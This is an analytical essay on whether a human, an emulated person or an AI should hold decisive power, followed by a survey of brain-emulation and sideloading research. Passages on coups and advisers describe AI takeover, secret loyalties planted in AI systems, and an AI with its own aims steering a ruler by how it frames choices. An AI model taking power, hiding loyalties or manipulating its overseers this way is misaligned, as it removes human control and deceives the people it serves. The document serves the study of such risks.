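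The most common reason for preferring a human was that almost nobody wants humanity to die out. A critic answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while he murdered millions, but he needed that circle. In the critic's view, if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he liked better, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. The defender of human rule replied that people mostly want things from other people, whether love or fear, so they need other people to exist. The critic thought AI companions might satisfy these desires just as well.

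Even a terrible human regime might eventually give way to a better one, whereas extinction is permanent. This favours a human ruler only to the extent that an AI takeover would kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the proportion of people who would die as very uncertain, and says that the survivors would still have lost control of the future.

Commenters also disagreed about how far a tyrant's cruelty would reach. One expected a dictator to make life miserable nearby but care little about distant galaxies, so that most of a settled universe might go well. Another asked why a selfish dictator would let anyone settle those galaxies when he could store their energy to prolong his own life.

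### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented only to show what the argument depends on. Suppose we score how good a mind's values are, where higher is better, and the scores for humans and for AIs each follow a bell curve. Human scores have an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores have an average of 1 and a spread of 3, so AIs are better on average but vary much more.

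Suppose first that only minds with values below −1 seize power. About 16 per cent of humans and 25 per cent of AIs fall below that line. The humans who seize power average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8, so the AIs make worse rulers even though AIs as a whole are kinder on average than humans.

Now suppose that the same proportion of AIs seize power, but that doing so has a correlation of only 0.3 with bad values. The rest depends on other traits, such as respect for law. The average among those who take over is

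average = m − r × s × k

where m is the group's average, s its spread, r the correlation between bad values and seizing power, and k a number set by the proportion who seize power. For the AIs, k is about 1.26, which gives 1 − 0.3 × 3 × 1.26, or about −0.1. For the humans, k is about 1.53.

| Assumption | Humans who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Only minds below −1 seize power | −1.5 | −2.8 |
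| Correlation of 0.3 for AIs only | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| Correlation of 0.3 for both | −0.5 | −0.1 |

If the correlation is the same for both groups, AI takeover comes out better when it is below about 0.44, and human takeover when it is above. Davidson in effect argues that the correlation is low for AIs and high for humans. Hubinger's objection is about the AIs' starting average. If that were −1 instead of 1, the AIs that seized power would average about −2.1 even with the low correlation, and humans would be the safer choice.

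### Taking power and being given it

All of this concerns people who seize power, while supporters of a benevolent ruler want to appoint one. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a country. They think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to try, even in established democracies. These people would not have been selected for their kindness to humanity in general, so their character can differ greatly from that of an appointed ruler.

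A ruler who is appointed, rather than one who seizes power, can be selected for good values. In the invented example, suppose that a panel picks the most promising of a thousand candidates, using evidence that correlates 0.3 with their real values. Its choice would average about 1, far above the usurper's −1.5 and level with an AI picked at random. But developers can also choose among AIs, and because AI values vary three times as much in the example, equally good evidence about a thousand AIs would raise the average three times as much. Any advantage for the human would have to come from better evidence, which is plausible because a person's record covers decades in which they were not trying to pass a test.

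An appointed ruler can also become a usurper. In ancient Rome, the Senate could have a dictator appointed for an emergency, normally for six months at most, and for centuries the dictators stepped down. Sulla then took the office without a time limit after winning a civil war. He eventually resigned, but Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. Both commanded armies loyal to them personally, and AI could make that kind of loyalty much easier to arrange. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or lawfully elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them.

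One of Davidson's commenters suggested appointing a future version of Claude, rather than a human, as a temporary guardian, with a fixed term after which humanity could replace it or end the arrangement. But somebody must be able to enforce a fixed term, whether the guardian is a person or an AI. Another commenter saw an advantage in a mind that does not change, since power could not corrupt it. An emulation would have to stop learning to be equally unchanging, and then it could hardly govern.

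### What a secure ruler would want

Supporters of human rule can also argue that choosing a bad ruler would matter less than people fear. The 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* makes this case about Putin, whom its author considers a pretty bad man. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew far more and had thought about it for far longer. The author argues that much of the cruelty of dictators comes from the need to stay in power, which forces them to pay off cronies and crush rivals, and that a completely secure ruler would no longer have to do either. The author also expects that nearly all rulers would, after enough reflection, want a universe full of flourishing people, because most of them have friends, love somebody and share an ordinary sense of beauty.

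A commenter replied that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. The commenter added that some want an inferior group to exist so that they can be cruel to it, and might still want this after reflecting, and expected that giving Putin advanced AI would be worse than extinction. The essayist thought that such a ruler might keep a few victims but would not want to fill the universe with them.

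*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* was written in reply, and in its discussion another commenter, an optimist about human rulers, put the chance of getting a sadistic "god-emperor" at about 10 per cent. The commenter reasoned that perhaps 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure, and that such people seek power more than others do. Both figures are guesses, but most people would find a 10 per cent chance alarming.

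A ruler's CEV is also what they would want after a process of reflection that nobody can make them go through. An actual ruler could refuse to reflect, or could order the AI to make their present opinions permanent. One participant in the second discussion suggested that religious believers might do this to make sure they never lost their faith. The essay is most persuasive when it argues, more narrowly, that a future shaped by a flawed human is probably better than an empty one. That comparison supports having a human ruler only if an autonomous AI would probably leave the future empty, which Davidson denies.

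### Orders that nobody can refuse

The summary of *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators now need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their policies, and that either group can refuse. Advanced AI could replace both. The report raises three concerns. The first is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to the head of an institution. The second is secret loyalty, where someone builds a hidden allegiance into systems that others then trust. The third is that a few people might keep AI's strongest abilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking to themselves.

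Citizens could also lose their influence more gradually. In a later interview by Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that once AI can do everything people do at a lower cost, citizens become a burden on the state. They could still campaign for a larger share of what AI produces, but they could not threaten to stop working. Duvenaud worried that governments that restricted civil liberties would then have an advantage over those that did not.

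When officials stall or workers strike, even a dictator learns that a policy is hurting people. An obedient AI workforce would carry out the same policy without resistance, so a benevolent ruler would lose this warning, even if none of the ruler's orders deserved refusal. The ruler could ask the AI for honest reports, but this works only while the ruler wants to hear them.

The proposal also faces a conflict between keeping AI a tool and restraining the ruler. If the AI obeys every order, nothing restrains the ruler. If its makers train it to refuse unlawful orders, as the report's recommended rules against misuse might require, it has to judge what the law allows. It then holds a small part of the power that the proposal was supposed to keep in human hands. This may be acceptable, since an AI that can only refuse is much less dangerous than one that can also command. But safety would then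 depend on the AI's values as well as the ruler's decency.

### The ruler's advisers

A human ruler would also have to rely on AI to understand the world. Someone who worked twelve hours a day and gave each decision five minutes could make 144 decisions a day. An emulation running five times as fast could make 720. Governing a whole planet takes many millions of decisions a day, so AI systems would make nearly all of them and choose which ones the ruler saw.

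Even a clear order leaves many decisions to the AI. If the ruler tells it to end hunger within a year, it has to decide whose land to use, how much force to use against people who object, and which side effects to report. It could ask the ruler about each point, but then it could work only as fast as the ruler could answer. Otherwise it has to predict what the ruler would want, which it can influence by how it presents the choices. An AI with its own aims could govern through a ruler who believed they were making every decision.

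Davidson thinks a human ruler could avoid catastrophic mistakes by following AI advice, but a ruler who always follows it has handed the decisions to the AI. A ruler who follows it only when it sounds right will reject it in the hardest cases, where human judgement is least reliable.

The commenter who made the 10 per cent estimate also looked at hereditary rulers who had lived fairly free of pressure, and judged that about half had governed well. The others had fallen under the influence of nobles and neglected everyone else. The commenter hoped that an unbiased AI would help a ruler escape that influence. Someone else in the discussion doubted this history, because kings benefit from the story that the king is good but his advisers deceive him.

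Some people might still want a human ruler to prevent AI takeover. If AI takeover would destroy everything of value and human rule would destroy a tenth of it, a human ruler is the better choice whenever the chance of AI takeover exceeds 10 per cent. This assumes that the ruler would prevent the takeover. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power. The plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other humans to control it. If the AI did hand power to the plotter, that would be at least some evidence that alignment was working. An appointed ruler would have more time for checks, but the prospect of anyone ruling the world would also give every rival project a reason to hurry.

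### A ruler who does not die

Many tyrannies have had no limit except the tyrant's death. One of Davidson's commenters listed mortality as an advantage of Stalin over a runaway AI, along with the need to sleep and the chance that a tyrant's children will be kinder. Others replied that a ruler with superhuman AI might become immortal and almost impossible to assassinate. An emulation with backups would have these advantages from the start.

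A mortal ruler brings a different danger, because each succession risks installing a bad ruler. If every new ruler independently had a 10 per cent chance of being a sadist, a line of seven would more likely than not include at least one. An undying ruler has to be chosen only once, which supporters can fairly claim as an advantage if they are confident in their choice. But a mistake in that choice would be permanent, and everyone who disagrees with the ruler would have a reason to act before the rule begins.

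Even an immortal ruler could in effect be replaced by a successor, because a thousand years of value drift may leave them with little in common with the person who took office. In the discussion of individual CEVs, one participant proposed a safeguard in which the later self must persuade a stored copy of the earlier self before making certain changes. This would let the ruler learn but prevent them from changing beyond recognition unnoticed. The participant recognised that a much cleverer later self might be able to persuade the earlier one of anything. Somebody would also have to run the stored copy, and whoever controlled the backups would arguably be the real ruler.

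Copying a ruler's mind also risks creating rival claimants to power. If two copies disagree after years apart, both remember taking office and have the same claim to it, and kingdoms have fought wars over weaker claims. A rule that the oldest running copy prevails would settle the dispute only if the AI systems, or whoever commanded them, enforced it.

### Dividing the power

The choice between one human and one AI leaves out the arrangement Popper would have preferred, in which nobody has final power. Davidson and colleagues recommend steps in that direction. They say AI projects should share their most advanced systems with several groups, enforce rules against misuse and audit the systems for secret loyalties. Governments should increase their oversight of these projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a single hidden loyalty cannot compromise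 all of those systems.

Several people could also share control of a single AI. Suppose, to use another invented example, that each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of being a sadist. If five independently chosen people decide by majority, the chance that sadists hold the majority is just under 1 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would make deliberate cruelty even less likely, but there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them was a sadist who could block anything the others wanted to do.

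If separate groups each have their own AI, no single vote controls everything. The groups can resist one another, but they can also fight or race, and one that pulls far enough ahead may come to dominate the others. Sharing the strongest systems also gives more people the chance to misuse them. One of Davidson's commenters suggested mutual inspection, in which each party lets the other's AI scan its computers for work on weapons of mass destruction and report only what crosses an agreed threshold. This could provide some of the protection that Turchin wants from a guardian without letting anyone see everything. The commenter saw speed as the main weakness, since a great many parties would have to join before the danger arrived.

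Divided power also lowers the standard that any single AI has to meet. An AI that holds only one share of power needs to be honest and willing to stop, but it does not need a complete and correct theory of what is good. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* argues that some traits that lead to good behaviour may be about as easy to train as obedience. Developers could work on these traits as a backup in case human control fails.

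An emulated person could also hold a share, a much smaller role than ruling the world. Wyeth's plan for more than ten emulations, in which a decent majority restrains the rest, is close to this. The protection depends on the holders being likely to fail in different ways. A council of ten copies of the same admirable person would share the same blind spots, as would ten different people who all took their advice from the same AI.

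## Whether a human brain could be emulated soon enough to matter

An emulated person could govern, advise or share power only if someone finished the emulation before AI built from scratch had settled who or what was in charge. By late 2026 nobody had faithfully emulated any animal, not even a worm whose wiring biologists had mapped forty years earlier.

### A worm with a complete map

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published the first map of its nervous system in 1986, after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. The map recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to another. Sceptics often ask why nobody has a convincing digital worm even though this map exists.

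Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons. The 1986 map combined pieces of several worms, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. The map showed which neurons touched but not how each neuron responds to its inputs. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes (sharp electrical pulses), and researchers have measured few of the ion channels (pores in the cell membrane) that shape the neurons' signals. OpenWorm, a community project that began simulating the worm in 2011, had to borrow missing values from other species.

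Much of the worm's signalling also bypasses its wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that no synapse connects. Experimenters have stimulated single neurons with light and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map suggested, because neurons released chemicals outside their synapses.

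Better recordings would help, but they are hard to make because a crawling worm can swing its head nearly twice its own width in a second. The best recordings capture only about half its neurons. Schons therefore thinks the lack of a worm emulation is weaker evidence against larger emulations than it seems, since a bigger animal can be easier to record. This argument addresses the worm's movement but not neuropeptides, which larger brains also use. The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, crawls in a realistic zigzag, but it cannot learn because its synapses never change.

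### What a simple model of the fly predicts

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting it, as the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same equation:

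dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting level of −52 millivolts, T is 20 milliseconds, and g is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, it raises g in the neurons it excites and lowers g in those it inhibits, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Without input, the voltage returns to its resting level. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all the constants from earlier work and tuned only one, the effect of a single synapse.

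They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths. The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, which researchers had thought made food attractive, would discourage feeding, and tests on living flies confirmed this.

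Some of the model's mistakes have a clear cause. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless it is already active. The model therefore missed a type of neuron that probably starts feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a type that seems to depend on neuropeptides, which the worm's map fails to capture too.

### What the 91 and 95 per cent measure

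When Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in March 2026, Andregg said it had "91% behavior accuracy". Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* reprints a claim that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Both figures appear to come from tests of the 2024 model, which had no body.

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions against experiments. They tested 106 of them in a single screen, activating one type of neuron at a time and watching whether the fly extended its proboscis. The others covered questions such as which neurons respond to water and which ones a fly needs in order to drink.

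| Predictions | Number tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Proboscis screen | 106 | 101 (95 per cent) |
| All others | 58 | About 49 (84 per cent) |
| Total | 164 | About 150 (91 per cent) |

The 95 per cent probably comes from the screen, where a high score was easy to get because most types of neuron had no effect. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. The model identified ten of the 14 types that did move the proboscis. That is impressive for a model with one tuned number, but neither percentage measures how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

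### Eon's virtual body and its critics

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the team built the demonstration by joining the 2024 brain model to an existing model of fly vision and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons and the brain model updates. The program then reads a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The readings steer controllers that engineers had already trained to imitate a fly's movements.

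The team compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It acknowledges that the visual activity in its video is somewhat "decorative", that it chose some links between brain and body by hand, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model in Eon's simulated fly and produce much the same video. The simulated fly also had none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, that turn commands into leg movements in a living fly.

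An experiment soon supported this criticism. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a worm's simulated nervous system to a fly's simulated body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them until the hybrid walked, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Their study, *The digital sphinx*, shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. Shuffling the wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, would be a better test. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell whether its fly was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that it was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

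Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. But the essay points out that by that definition the 2024 model was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses real anatomy. Carboncopies wants the field to agree on definitions and tests of success. An agreed test would matter even more for a human emulation, because its makers would have a strong motive to declare it faithful.

Two maps published in 2026 include the missing nerve cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first in June. The team found that local circuits in the body parts involved, rather than a single command centre in the brain, often control a movement. Leaving out the nerve cord is therefore a serious omission. The second map, of a male fly, followed in September and covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's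 *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

Enthusiasts soon used the male fly's connectome to play the video games Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". But the nerve cord could change a great deal, because a simulated brain can now drive a simulated body through wiring mapped from a real fly.

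Eon's emulated fly could not form lasting memories even with better wiring, because its synapses never change. A human emulation with the same limitation would be like the patient H.M., who could not form new lasting memories of events.

### Mapping a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping them all could take up to 17 years. According to Schons, the Trust estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that paying people to correct the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. A mouse neuron branches so widely that checking one can take 40 hours or more.

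Schons now sees a path to a complete map in about five years for $100 million, because of three advances. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a polymer that swells it up to twenty times its normal size, so light microscopes can show detail that used to require electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit laboratory, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins. Coloured antibodies make these combinations visible, so software can tell neighbouring cells apart. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system trained to recognise the shape of real neurons, rejects implausible joins and reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

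Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 leaves roughly $90 million to $260 million. AI tracing therefore removes most of the cost, but barcodes and cheaper imaging would still have to bring the whole project down to $100 million. That figure is probably optimistic, because in the same essay Schons estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nobody has come close to this scale. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain, and only a small part of it has been proofread by people. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

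A map is also only part of an emulation. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Researchers can already run very large simulations. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But its builders relied on databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse.

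### From a mouse to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. To map one for about $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to a cent per neuron.

Estimates of the cost of the first human brain map differ widely. Schons multiplies the cost of a mouse map by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning alone would cost perhaps $4 billion if engineers could combine the best expansion methods with much faster microscopes. A project would need about 16,000 of those microscopes to finish scanning in a year. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes, about a million times the size of the wiring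 diagram that software would extract from them.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120th of natural speed. They had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation therefore contained almost none of the information that distinguishes one person from another.

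Recording a living human brain in full is much harder than simulating one. Microscopes can now follow about a million mouse neurons, taking 20 readings of each per second. Following every human neuron at the rate Schons thinks necessary would require 17.2 trillion readings per second, about 860,000 times as many as microscopes take now. So modellers will have to work out what most neurons do from the structure of dead tissue, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

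Zanichelli and colleagues recommend first studying small animals to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity. Researchers have recorded about 70,000 neurons in one young zebrafish and then imaged its brain, which lets them compare what each cell did with how it looks. If rules learned from fish and flies also work in mammals, developers may need far fewer recordings of human brains.

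### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Much of this depends on proteins in the neuron's membrane, such as ion channels and receptors. In the dialogue about his uploading plan, davidad gave about a 70 per cent chance that missing information about membrane proteins would be a blocker, and about 30 per cent for glia, the non-neuronal cells that support neurons and may also affect their signalling. If the two risks were independent, the chance that at least one would stop a project that relied on wiring alone would be about 79 per cent.

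Expansion microscopy can reveal some of these proteins. Antibodies can label up to about 20 kinds in repeated rounds of staining, but each round adds time and expense, and Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. Scanning destroys the brain, so developers could not go back to label an important protein they had missed.

One commenter on the fly essay argued that a simplified copy of a brain might work well enough, because living brains are noisy and artificial networks still work after rough treatment. Another replied that this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong excitatory inputs, all active, and a model gets each one wrong by about 30 per cent at random. The errors nearly cancel, leaving the total wrong by about 0.3 per cent. But if the model overstates every input by 30 per cent, the total is 30 per cent too high.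 The second commenter gave the example of LSD, a tiny amount of which transforms experience because it shifts signalling in the same way across the brain. The first commenter thought tests on small samples of living tissue would expose such errors.

Learning is probably the hardest part to copy. Most models keep synapse strengths fixed, and the 2026 memo suggests that a human copy with this limitation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy them at set times to read their state. Nobody knows how many of these measurements they would need, but a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

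### Preserving a brain until someone can scan it

A source person could also have their brain preserved and leave the scanning to later generations. In the leading method, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to preserve the brain's structure, add a chemical that prevents ice crystals, and store the brain at about −135°C. A team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize in 2018 for preserving a pig's brain this way, and McIntyre co-founded the company Nectome to develop the method for people.

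Preservation gives researchers time to discover which molecules matter before they destroy anything. But fixation kills the brain and doesn't bring emulation any closer. An AI safety researcher preserved in 2026 and emulated in 2060 would also know nothing about the AI systems developed in between.

### The forecasts compared

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, and guesses that the first human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars. This optimistic estimate assumes success with the smaller animals, and Schons acknowledges that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise estimates "a few decades".

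These dates are too early for person-based AI. Schons expects developers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be generic, and a faithful copy of a chosen individual would come later.

Past progress suggests an even longer wait. Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete map grew from 302 neurons to 139,255, doubling about every 4.3 years. At that rate, researchers would finish a human map around 2107. To finish one by the late 2040s, they would have to double the size of the largest map about every 15 months. New tools may allow this, since so much of the old cost was human labour. But large brain projects have disappointed before. Schons recalls the Blue Brain Project, which set out in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. Europe's Human Brain Project later took up related goals with about €1 billion. The two projects produced useful tools and data but missed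 several of their original aims.

AI is moving much faster than emulation. The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, roughly ten thousand times as much as emulation, which receives perhaps tens of millions. Even a quick start on the human brain would use up much of the time left before AGI. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) described a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and reported doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

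### Whether AI or a pause could change the order

Advanced AI could shorten the wait for emulation dramatically. It could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulations. But even a superintelligence would have to wait for some of the biology. The memo estimates how long the main steps would take with its help:

| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature |
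| Test the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Researchers must scan a brain, compare behaviour and correct mistakes |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Money could speed up imaging by buying more microscopes, but it could not make cells grow faster. The steps must also happen mostly in sequence. The memo's author thinks the whole process would take about half a year if everything went well, and could easily take more than a year. Checking that a copy kept its character over several years would take longer, because the animal or person used for comparison has to live through those years.

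Schons is more cautious about how much AI would help, because emulation depends on physical work, specialised equipment and skills that people acquire through years of practice. Suppose half of a 24-year programme is laboratory work that AI cannot speed up. Even if AI did the other half instantly, the programme would still take 12 years. The memo's much shorter estimate assumes that a superintelligence redesigns the laboratory work too, and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment so that as much of the work as possible can be done in parallel.

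On either view, this kind of help cannot make emulation come first, because the AI that provides it would already exist. Supporters who want a person to be the first superintelligence would need everyone to stop improving AI while the emulation caught up. They might pause at roughly human-level AI and use it to finish an emulation in a year or two, but they would have to trust the AI with the work that everyone's safety was supposed to depend on. Or they might pause earlier, while AI was still too weak to be dangerous, and wait decades for emulation.

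The length of the wait matters because a pause can collapse. If the chance of collapse were 5 per cent a year, a pause would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20.

The memo applies similar reasoning to whether funding emulation now would help. Suppose an emulation will be ready T months into a pause, and early funding makes it ready Δ months sooner. The funding makes a difference only if the pause would have collapsed during those last Δ months. If the pause has a constant risk h of ending each month, the chance of this is about hΔe^(−hT), which is at most Δ/(eT). By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent before AGI would save only 0.3 months out of 12, so the chance of making a difference would be at most 0.9 per cent.

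The saving is small because the author expects advanced AI to redo most of the earlier research in a few months. If AI development were paused early, no such AI would exist, and a map of a mouse brain or a table of learning rules finished now could save years. Funding emulation today is therefore useful mainly if governments stop AI well short of human level and keep it there for decades.

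## Whether a person can be learned from records instead of scanned

Anyone with a large file of material about a person can make an imitation model of them now, without waiting for better microscopes or a pause in AI development. It is unclear how much of the person such a model captures.

### Making an imitation from a personal file

In sideloading, developers would adjust a general model of a human mind until it behaved like a chosen person. The name comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, whose hero expects to die and adjusts a model of himself so that it can help his son. Turchin considered sideloading as a substitute for brain scanning in his draft about an emulated guardian, but he did not see how developers could give the model the person's memories without a long education.

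Language models that accept very long prompts solved part of that problem. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how to model a living person with a book-length prompt. The prompt opens with about 30 rules that would work for anybody, including instructions to reason about the person before answering and to write out the character's thoughts and actions as well as speech.

The facts about the person come next, ranked by how well they predict behaviour. Age, nationality and mother tongue are near the top because they affect almost everything someone says. A detail such as the name of an old teacher can go in a separate memory file, which the software searches when needed. Another file holds chat logs, from which the model copies the person's style. Turchin's facts came to about 300,000 tokens (text fragments of a few characters each), and his memory file, mostly diaries from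 the past 15 years, added 800,000.

Turchin then questioned the model about his childhood, friends and research. When it got a fact wrong, he added to the file, and when it didn't sound like him, he added a rule, such as an instruction to be less rude. After about a month he rated it 70 per cent correct on facts, 20 per cent accurate on style and personality, and close to zero on original insight. These ratings are one person's judgment of an imitation of himself, made with 2024 models. But a safety project would mainly want character and insight, which he found hardest to copy.

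Some of the faults he lists in *Sideloading* would matter a great deal in a powerful system. The imitation was cruder and more aggressive than he is, probably because the model fell back on a stereotype of men of his age and nationality. When a question was hard, the model tended to stop imitating him and answer as an ordinary AI assistant, using knowledge he does not have. If a guardian did the same, the underlying model would decide the difficult cases instead of the chosen person.

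Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further, which changes its internal settings. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell his real answers from the model's more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not. Turchin prefers a long prompt because anyone can read and correct a text file and move it to a better model when one appears.

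### An experiment with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's records and asked it to predict answers withheld from it.

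In the original results, models built from the interviews matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, about 85 per cent as often as the people matched themselves two weeks later. A revision of the study, using Claude Opus 5.5, compares several kinds of record:

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
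|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, or the average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Both, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The best result without fine-tuning is 92 per cent of people's own consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same measure. Interviews and surveys together therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and a person's own consistency, which is substantial, though not as close to a copy as 92 per cent may sound.

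Predictions were much worse for the games, in which players had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might betray them. Rich records did not improve these predictions, and the prompted models were at best marginally better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The fine-tuned model had a smaller error, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that predictions in an earlier version of the study also scored lowest on the games.

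Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people profess without showing how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. The extra records did not help with the games, which come closer than the survey to what a project would need to know about a future guardian, although playing for small sums is very different from controlling the world's computers.

### Where the imitations fail

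Market researchers and social scientists often call such models digital twins. An earlier test of twins built from more than 500 answers per person had encouraging results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that they were 71.7 per cent accurate, about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20, which means the twins could account for about 4 per cent of the differences between people (0.20 squared).

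The 500 answers also made little difference to accuracy. On a scale where 1 means no error, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 0.734 for a generic model given no information about them. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they were modeled on.

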